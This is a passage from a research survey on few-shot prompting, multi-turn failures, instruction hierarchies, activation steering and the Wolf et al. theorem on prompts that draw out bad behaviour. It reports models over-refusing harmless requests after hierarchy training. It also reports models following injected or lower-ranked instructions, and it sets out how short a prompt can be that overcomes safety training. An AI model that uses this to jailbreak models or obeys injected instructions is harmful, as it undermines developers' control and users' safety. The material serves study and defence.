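| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' improvement on mathematics as nearly continuous, but on geometry the 14-billion-weight model's entire gain came between 64 and 128 solutions. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on geometry. Reasoning models therefore don't always benefit from more examples.

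To find out whether the models used the solutions, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's geometry score from 67.0 to 65.8 and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1 to 70.6. The researchers conclude that the models absorb procedures from the demonstrations. But between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with the right solutions and 8.1 with the mismatched ones, so most of its gain did not depend on the solutions matching the questions. About half of Qwen3-14B's gain did depend on this. The scores are consistent with a test of 479 questions, on which the two drops would amount to only 6 and 12 answers.

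Similar examples, which help in classification, did not help here. On the reasoning tasks, prompts with the most similar questions did worse than prompts with the least similar ones, perhaps because two problems can look alike and need different methods. Order also mattered more as the number of solutions grew, the reverse of the pattern in classification. Chung and colleagues suspected that abrupt changes of topic were to blame. They represented each demonstration as a vector $e_i$ and measured the angle at which the sequence turns:

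$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

Three demonstrations at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, taken in that order, give an angle of 0°. The order 0, 2, 1 doubles back, so its angle is 180°. Orders with a smaller total angle tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.55 on mathematics. Choosing a smooth order raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points with 64 solutions, but by only 0.2 with 128.

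### Whether reasoning models need examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. It gives no figures for this claim, which does not hold for every task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 30 examples raised R1's accuracy from 76.8 to 91.3 per cent when it sorted Amazon reviews into five levels. The gains that Chung and colleagues found on mathematics are easier to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim, because a prompt with 128 solutions can outperform one with 16 even if a prompt with none would outperform both.

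One possible explanation is that a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the border between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention that examples can show better than a description. Examples may also do harm by leading a model to imitate a style of solution that suits it less well than its own. In line with this, Chung and colleagues found that demonstrations written by the model worked better than those supplied with the dataset, even when some of the model's solutions ended in a wrong answer.

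Developers' advice differs by model. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI told users of its o1 and o3 generation to try a prompt without examples first and to add a few if the output has complex requirements. It warned that examples that do not closely match the instructions can make results worse. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* also advises prompting reasoning models differently from its other models. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements.

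In an earlier guide, Anthropic recommended three to five varied examples and said that more would improve performance. *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, still lists examples as a technique. Neither guide supports this advice with measurements, and the advice is consistent with the idea that examples help most when they supply something the instructions leave out.

### What length does on its own

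A longer prompt can also make the relevant part harder for a model to use. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. The models they tested are now several generations old.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) gives more recent evidence that length can outweigh the benefit of good material. When the researchers added more high-quality context to a prompt, accuracy rose at first, but as the prompt kept growing, it fell below all their baselines, including a prompt with no demonstrations. In a related test, cutting the number of demonstrations to match the length of a standard few-shot prompt restored accuracy to about 68 per cent.

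The paper concludes that length alone is enough to cause the loss. It also attributes the loss to demonstrations distracting the model from the problem. The effects of distraction and length are hard to separate when the added text is relevant, so a comparison with irrelevant padding of the same length would be useful.

Bertsch and colleagues found no such decline, even with thousands of examples. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A classifier can succeed by finding a few similar examples among any number of others, while a model that reasons through a problem has to keep using the details of the question as it writes. Whatever the reason, the results show that longer prompts are not always better or always worse.

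### Earlier tasks that interfere with later ones

A long context often contains more than one task. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, tested whether examples of one task impair the next. They trained small transformers on two kinds of rule with two-dimensional inputs, linear ones and quadratic ones:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=\frac{w_1x_1^2+w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt3}$$

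Each training sequence followed a single rule. In the tests, up to 20 examples of a linear rule came first, then up to 20 of a quadratic rule, and the network had to predict another quadratic output. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, its error was almost always close to zero. The more linear examples came first, the higher the error. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but each helped less than the one before.

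A simple calculation shows why old examples can keep affecting predictions after the task changes. Suppose a predictor fits one curve $y=wx^2$ to the whole prompt by least squares. From the example (1, 3) alone, it estimates that $w$ is 3. If (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line $y=2x$, come first, the estimate is 21/18, or about 1.17. Two more points from the true curve $y=3x^2$, (2, 12) and (1, 3), raise it only to 72/35, or about 2.06. A predictor that allowed for a change of task could discard the first two points, but these networks' training did not reward that.

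The order of training affected how well the networks recovered. Those trained first on linear rules and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the task changed to quadratic. However, they did much worse when the task changed from quadratic to linear, so part of their advantage may come from forgetting linear rules. Networks trained on both kinds in random order recovered least. Rød and colleagues caution against applying the numbers to large language models, which train on many documents that change subject.

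In 2023, Coleman and colleagues tested a chat model, Vicuna-13B, on questions about short stories. They chose stories on which the model scored 100 per cent when each story had its own context. Its accuracy fell to about 75 per cent when eight stories shared one context, though almost any change would have lowered a perfect score somewhat. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the loss, but deleting old stories kept accuracy stable.

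### Generated text as evidence

During next-token training, the text before each prediction comes from the training data. When the model generates an answer, a growing share of the preceding text is its own output, which the network processes in the same way as text from any other source. An early guess in an answer therefore affects later predictions much as a statement by the user would.

The Bayesian account described earlier shows how this can make one run differ from another. Suppose 90 per cent of training documents have a careful writer, who makes an error in 1 per cent of steps, and 10 per cent have a careless one, who makes an error in 20 per cent. An ideal predictor of such text starts with an error rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9 per cent. If its first step contains an error, the probability that it is continuing a careless writer's document rises from 10 to 69 per cent, and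 the chance of an error at the next step rises to 14.1 per cent. If the first step is correct, the chance falls to 2.6 per cent. Averaged over many runs, the error rate at the second step is still 2.9 per cent, but it is now much higher in some runs than in others.

Real models are not ideal predictors, and post-training aims to make them write like careful authors regardless of the preceding text. How much their own mistakes still mislead them has to be measured experimentally.

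### Instructions spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One example is a problem about how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, then the target of 60, and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message would probably give three hours, but the right answer is five.

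A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten conversations for each instruction and condition. As a control, they gave the model all the pieces at once as a list. The table shows average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the study:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
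|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent of their original value when the pieces came one at a time. They fell by about 5 per cent with the list, so rewording alone cannot explain the loss. The scoring was lenient, because a conversation counted as a success if the model gave a correct answer at any turn. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

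Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lower ability. They measure ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability more than doubled. But four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On these tasks, a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so it is scored as perfectly able and completely unreliable. It would get the same scores if it succeeded in only six runs because it had become worse at the task.

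The best evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers performance comes from a test in which the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 over four tasks, up from 59.1 without the recap. It scored 90.9 when given the same list with no earlier conversation. The final messages contained the same information, so the earlier turns must account for most of the 14-point difference. The researchers also found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, relied on their own earlier wrong answers, and gave too much weight to the first and last turns.

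Turning off random sampling reduced GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in the split conversations it stayed at about 30 points even with sampling off for both the model and the simulated user. Small numerical differences can still occasionally change a token, and every later turn in a conversation builds on that token.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They argue that models do worse in these conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, and they report a method that significantly reduces the drop in performance. The high scores on complete instructions support their claim that the models have the necessary skills. The recap test is harder to reconcile with their account, because by then the user had stated everything. Both explanations may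 be partly right, since a model could misjudge a request, give a wrong answer and then rely on that answer.

The simulated user also never gives two facts at once, unlike most people. Laban and colleagues nevertheless think real conversations may go worse, because the simulated ones always ended with all the necessary information provided. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so the size of the drop may have changed since.

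### Do errors compound?

A well-known argument holds that autoregressive models must fail at long tasks. If each step is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and steps are independent, the probability of completing $n$ steps without an error is

$$P=(1-\epsilon)^n$$

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the model completes 100 steps without an error 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends this about tenfold, to 693 steps.

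The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine tasks in ten and gets 10 per cent of steps wrong on the tenth. Its average accuracy per step is still 99 per cent, but it completes 100 steps without an error 90 per cent of the time, because its errors are concentrated in a few tasks. The result also depends on what counts as a step, since many tokens have several acceptable alternatives and an unlikely word is not necessarily a mistake.

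The argument also assumes that an error is permanent. The procedure for generating text never erases a token, but a model can write that an earlier line was wrong and continue from a corrected one. If a model that has gone wrong returns to a correct path with probability $r$ at each step, the probability that it is on a correct path after $n$ steps is

$$P_n=\frac{r}{r+\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon}{r+\epsilon}\,(1-\epsilon-r)^n$$

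With $r=0$ this is the original formula. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $r=0.2$, the probability levels off at 95 per cent, however long the task is. If $r$ equals $\epsilon$, the probability falls towards one half, and if $r$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, it eventually falls below one half.

DeepSeek's work on reasoning models shows how training can encourage correction. For its experimental model R1-Zero, the training program sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded those with the right final result. It then scored each answer relative to the group:

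$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each of them scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58, ignoring a separate reward for format. The score applies to the whole answer, so when an answer takes a wrong turn and recovers, training also reinforces the tokens that began the recovery.

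During this training, R1-Zero began to reconsider its own work. In one example, it expanded an equation into a fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the start of the problem. Its use of "wait" in such passages rose suddenly at one point in training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of reconsideration. These words alone don't prove that the second attempt is better than the first.

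Accuracy is stronger evidence. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent while its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. If every token carried a 1 per cent risk of a fatal error, answers of that length would almost never be right. But a risk of about 1 in 4,000 per token would give the same 77.9 per cent for 1,000-token answers without any correction, so the score alone cannot show how often the model corrects its mistakes. Measuring that would require inserting errors into the model's reasoning and counting how often it recovers.

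A model's ability to correct its errors also depends on the setting. When Laban and colleagues spread instructions over several turns, R1 and o3 lost about as much performance as the other models. The two models' answers were a third longer than the others', and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. A model solving a mathematics problem can check a doubtful line against the question, but in a conversation its own assumptions may look much like things the user said, which makes it less likely to check them.

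## Controlling a model through its context

A few-shot prompt works because any text in the context can change the probabilities of what comes next. This makes a model hard to control, because text that nobody meant as an instruction or example can change those probabilities too.

Suppose one of the film reviews in the earlier prompt quotes another website: "Their page says 'Review: Dull from start to finish. Sentiment: positive', which baffled me." The quotation looks like a demonstration with a wrong label. A base model receives the instructions, the demonstrations and the new review as one sequence of tokens, and no separate input marks the quotation as part of the data. The quotation's effect on the answer depends on the patterns the network learned in training.

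Chat models receive special tokens that mark where the system prompt and each message begin. These tokens are part of the same sequence as the text, so a model has to learn in post-training how they should affect its output.

### Prompting compared with post-training

OpenAI compared the two ways of making GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, produced InstructGPT in three steps. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first network to earn high scores from the reward model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people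 will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. OpenAI also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix that made it act more like an assistant. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT won 71 per cent of the time against this version of GPT-3.

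If people's preferences follow the formula above, 85 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 1.73 and 71 per cent to 0.90. By that measure, the prefix closed about half the gap. Closing the rest took tens of thousands of training prompts and a lot of human labelling.

Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it over GPT-3. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, though that comparison did not include the few-shot version of GPT-3. Contractors who had not supplied any training data had similar preferences to those who had.

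Fine-tuning a model does not always work better than giving it a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, and people preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80 per cent of the time. Both collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but those two types made up only about 18 per cent of the requests from OpenAI's customers.

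Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a prompt can replace much more of post-training. They took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written at the same point. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7 per cent of the time and among its three most likely 92.2 per cent of the time. The others were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", or words that begin a refusal or a warning.

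These percentages understate the effect of post-training. At each position, the base model predicted the next token from the chat model's answer so far, so it never had to begin an answer itself. In a 200-token answer, 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the model refuses. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

They then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with a description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three model answers in a friendly, structured style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results on 1,000 instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

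| Model | Base model, question in a simple template | Base model with the prompt | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The largest change was in safety, where Llama 2 70B's score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. One of the three example answers responded to a question about torturing a friend who had stolen money, but it accounts for little of this rise, because the score was already 4.88 with only the description and an example answer about renewable energy.

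### Where the examples fall short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10:

| Model | Base with prompt, first answer | Base with prompt, follow-up | Post-trained, first answer | Post-trained, follow-up |
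|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The prompt did better than post-training only on first answers, and only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-answer score barely changed with the prompt but rose by 1.6 points with post-training. Lin and colleagues' earlier result therefore reflects the quality of post-training in 2023 as much as the power of prompts.

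The follow-up scores were low partly because each example in the prompt was a single question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still more than a point below the post-trained version's. Fine-tuning on single exchanges improved follow-up answers, even though the training data contained no follow-ups either. A model seems to stick more closely to the conversation format of examples in its prompt than to that of the same examples used as training data.

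Scores for first answers rose with up to about 20 or 30 good examples and then levelled off, whereas classification accuracy keeps rising with hundreds. A few answers may already show most of what examples can convey about how an assistant writes.

Matching answers to questions mattered far more than matching labels to inputs did in the experiments with random labels. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81. Moving each answer to the next question lowered the score to 2.13, below the 6.25 it scored with no examples. A wrong label on a film review is still a possible label, but a prompt in which no answer matches its question demonstrates a different task, which the model seems to have continued.

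Part of the prompt's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues chose tokens. They always took the most probable token and discouraged repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, and 7.00 with the prompt. The base model's scores depended heavily on the settings, while the post-trained model did about equally well with all of them. Post-training therefore made good answers more reliable, even where the base model could already produce them.

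Prompting is still a reasonable choice when there is very little data. On Llama 3.1 8B, putting 20 to 30 examples in the prompt worked about as well for first answers as fine-tuning on at least 2,000 examples. On Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods performed equally well with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Neither a prompt nor ordinary instruction tuning settles what a model should do when two instructions conflict. A developer may want a shopping assistant to discuss only the shop's products, while a user wants help with homework. Web pages and documents can also contain instructions that neither the developer nor the user wrote, and a model may follow them.

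Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools such as web search last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not become a gardening adviser.

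OpenAI taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. In tasks such as summarising a text, they generated answers with an extra system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data, then trained the model to give those answers without the message, which moved the prompt's effect into the weights.

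The trained model was more robust on all the tests. Its protection of the system message improved by 63 per cent, and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, improved by more than 30 per cent. The training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model also ignored or refused more harmless requests. A score for resisting instructions means little without a score for following acceptable ones, because a model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would pass any test with conflicting instructions but be useless.

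Tests in 2025 found that many models did not keep to such a ranking. *Control Illusion* (2025) used pairs of simple rules that conflict, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. Putting one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message did not reliably determine which one the models followed. Each rule is easy to follow alone, so the models are unlikely to have failed because they couldn't follow the rules.

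Telling a model about the ranking did not help much either. *IHEval* (2025) added a message that ranked the system prompt first, then the user's current message, then the conversation history and tool output. Scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did not noticeably improve, and Llama averaged below 20 with or without the message. If a model has not learned to treat sources differently, the stated ranking may be just another instruction.

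*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over format, wording and style, where a program can check which instruction the model followed. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and in others the position of an instruction made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence on larger models.

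When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but a simple classifier could predict from its activations which one it would follow. Adding a vector to those activations raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for separating instructions from data or for ranking them. The Llama results qualify that diagnosis, because the model evidently has some internal process that settles conflicts, though it may not represent the authority of each source. The intervention was tested on one model and four of the benchmark's 41 conflicts.

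Further training can raise the success rate considerably. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, generating new difficult examples as the model improved. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, with little loss of other abilities. They warn that such training can go wrong in several ways. A model may fail a test because it cannot carry out the instruction at all, or it may learn to refuse whenever two instructions differ.

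A success rate of 94.1 per cent is still low for some uses. If a model had that chance of handling each conflict correctly, and conflicts were independent, it would handle 20 in a row correctly only about 30 per cent of the time. Everyday conflicts are probably easier than those in the benchmarks, some of which come from people trying to make the model fail. But someone who tries repeatedly can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

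Training on conflicts whose right answer a program can compute can avoid unclear examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each. For example, if the system prompt asks for the words of a sentence in reverse order and the user asks for capital letters, the programs supply both the answer to prefer and the answer to avoid. Separate tests are needed to show whether a model trained this way also ranks vaguer instructions correctly.

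Results from different tests are hard to compare. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that some focus on particular kinds of rule, some on realistic system prompts, and others on the language of the instruction or on many explicit levels of privilege. IHEval includes tools but supplies the tool calls and their output in advance. An agent chooses its own calls, and each result can affect the next choice, so an early mistake about which instruction to follow may lead to others.

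### Whether training can rule a behaviour out

Post-training usually makes an unwanted answer less likely without making it impossible. The reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT included a penalty for moving away from the model that had trained on the contractors' answers. If $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and we leave aside an extra term that preserves ordinary text prediction, the best possible result of such training is

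$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, if answer A's reward is 3 points lower than answer B's, the odds of A relative to B are multiplied by $e^{-6}$, or about 1/400. This factor can be very small, but it is never zero.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring back any behaviour that keeps some probability. They give each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and they write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

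$$p=\alpha\,p_-+(1-\alpha)\,p_+$$

The theorem has three assumptions. The prior weight $\alpha$ of the bad part must be greater than zero. The bad part must stay bad, with an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. And however long the text already is, each further sentence drawn from the bad part must favour it over the good part by more than $\beta$ nats on average. Then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt of

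$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log4\right)$$

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma+\epsilon$. With $\alpha$ at one in 66 million, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 4.3 sentences. The first two values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

The length is so short because it depends on the *logarithm* of the prior. In the earlier Bayesian calculation for flipped review labels, each flipped demonstration multiplied the odds of the flipped convention by nine, so one demonstration brings prior odds of 1 to 9 to even. If further training cut the prior odds by a factor of 729, to 1 to 6,561, four flipped demonstrations would bring them to even, because $9^4=6{,}561$.

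The strength of each demonstration matters too. If labellers were more careful, so that a flipped demonstration multiplied the odds by 99, two would be enough even with starting odds of 1 to 6,561. Wolf and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in Llama 2 13B. Their estimate of $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the base model, and they conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to distinguish from good behaviour.

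Some common safeguards increase the length of the prompt needed to make a model misbehave, but a long enough prompt still works. An opening prompt that encourages good behaviour adds sentences in proportion to its length. In the review example, each ordinary demonstration at the start would take one more flipped demonstration to cancel. In a conversation, the model's own good replies have the same effect, so a user needs more text than in a single prompt. Generating several answers and keeping the best adds much less. With 100 answers and $\beta=5$, the extra length is log(100)/5, or less than one sentence.

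Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They could not extract the bad part of the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted behaviour, such as disagreeableness, and used it to generate text. The chat model's behaviour worsened as it received more of this text. The change came after about three sentences, roughly the length the fitted curve suggested. The model's default system prompt delayed it by about one sentence.

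### Why a real model may escape the theorem

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the first formula requires no assumptions. The assumption that the bad part stays bad after every prompt is much stronger. Post-training can include conversations that begin badly and then recover, and a model trained on them may write something better after a bad passage. In the review example, this would be like adding documents whose labels are flipped at first and later return to normal. Such training changes how the model responds to the evidence in a prompt, which lowering the prior alone does not do.

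Evidence may also accumulate more slowly than the theorem requires. If the tenth sentence of a kind provides less evidence than the first, the required prompt can become much longer and may no longer fit in the context window. Wolf and colleagues give a version of their result for evidence that weakens as the prompt gets longer, but the required length then grows faster than the logarithm of the prior.

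The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find from outside. It also applies only to the score of the next sentence, and a model that starts an answer badly could correct itself later. It covers only the model, while a product can also have a separate filter that blocks the input or withholds every answer, and can limit what the model can do. The result is best read as a warning against relying on a low probability measured with ordinary prompts, because an unusual prompt can make the same behaviour likely.

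### Prompting and steering as one kind of change

Activation steering controls a model without changing its prompt or weights. A developer adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, much as researchers did with function vectors. This vector is typically the average of the activations over texts that show some trait, minus the average over texts that do not.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, treats examples and steering as two ways of shifting the same quantity, the odds the model gives to a concept. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale. For $N$ examples and a steering strength of $m$,

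$$\log\frac{p(\text{concept})}{1-p(\text{concept})}=b+a\,m+g\,N^{s}$$

The constant $b$ is the starting level, $a$ is the effect of steering, and $g$ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent $s$ is below 1 when each new example counts for less than the one before.

Suppose $b=-6$, $g=1$ and $s=0.5$. Without steering, the probability of the behaviour is 12 per cent with 16 examples, 50 per cent with 36 and 88 per cent with 64. Steering towards the concept by 2 units moves the halfway point from 36 examples down to 16, and steering away from it by 2 units moves it up to 64. If evidence accumulated in equal steps, the two shifts would be the same size. Here steering away gives more protection because it moves the halfway point by 28 examples rather than 20, which is the kind of escape from the theorem described above.

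The main experiments used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of 1,000 questions that asked whether the model would make a given statement. Each set matched a character type, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Up to 128 earlier questions, answered in character, served as examples. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for "Yes" could not produce the result.

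The formula closely predicted the model's average behaviour. For steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The predicted number of examples at the halfway point had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured number. The formula also worked on a task with relabelled sentiment categories. Bigelow and colleagues also tested two other models of similar size.

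These figures are less surprising than they look. The researchers fitted four constants to each set of questions and predicted the results at each test strength from a fit to the rest of the series, so much of the prediction is filling in gaps on a smooth curve. The formula describes averages better than individual answers. A close fit also doesn't prove that the network represents a belief and updates it, because any process that adds up influences before computing the final probabilities could produce similar curves.

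Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and very large vectors stopped having the expected effect. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The study tested only concepts that are either present or absent, and only one way of building the vectors.

The shape of the curve is the most useful part for testers because a behaviour can stay rare over dozens of examples and then become common over the next few dozen. A safe result with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will be safe with a long one. In the numerical example, a tester who stopped at 4 examples would see the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time.

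### The prompt as a choice of character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same process less formally, in terms of characters. It separates the simulator, which is the base model together with the sampling procedure and the user interface, from the simulacra, which are the characters the simulator can produce. Because the base model has learned from text by and about all sorts of people, it can write as a pleasant character or an unpleasant one. A prompt makes some characters more likely than others, but according to the paper, a dialogue agent has no character of its own beneath the roles it plays.

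The results can still be harmful. If a character with access to email sends a threatening message, the recipient gets a real threat, whether or not anything in the system intends it. According to the paper, the distinction between acting a part and acting for oneself starts to look moot in such cases.

The account explains quite well why Lin's prompt works, because a description of a helpful assistant and three of its answers identify a familiar kind of speaker. It also explains why shuffled answers did so much damage in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, since no competent assistant answers the previous question instead of the current one. The mixture in Wolf's theorem expresses the same idea mathematically, if its two parts are read as good and bad characters.

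The idea that a prompt works by setting which speaker the model imitates explains some results poorly. GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word even after 100 examples, and imitating a different speaker probably would not have helped, because the network lacked the ability. Separating demonstrations with a question mark cut GPT-4o's exam score to less than half its average, although a question mark hardly suggests an ignorant speaker. Evo2 learned rules from strings of DNA letters, which have no speaker. Stored skills, tokens and copying circuits explain these cases better.

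The account also doesn't explain how models rank instructions. A good assistant would presumably put the developer's rules before the user's, yet some post-trained models did the opposite, and others ignored the difference. Saying that these models play a different assistant only restates the result, unless there is some way to identify the character before observing the behaviour.

Researchers can test whether examples in a prompt select a whole character or only teach the model a rule for answering one kind of question. If they select a character, examples of one trait should also bring out others that tend to go with it, even when no example mentions them. If the model has picked up only a rule, the other traits should not change. The main tests by Bigelow and colleagues cannot separate the two, because their questions measured the same trait that the examples showed.
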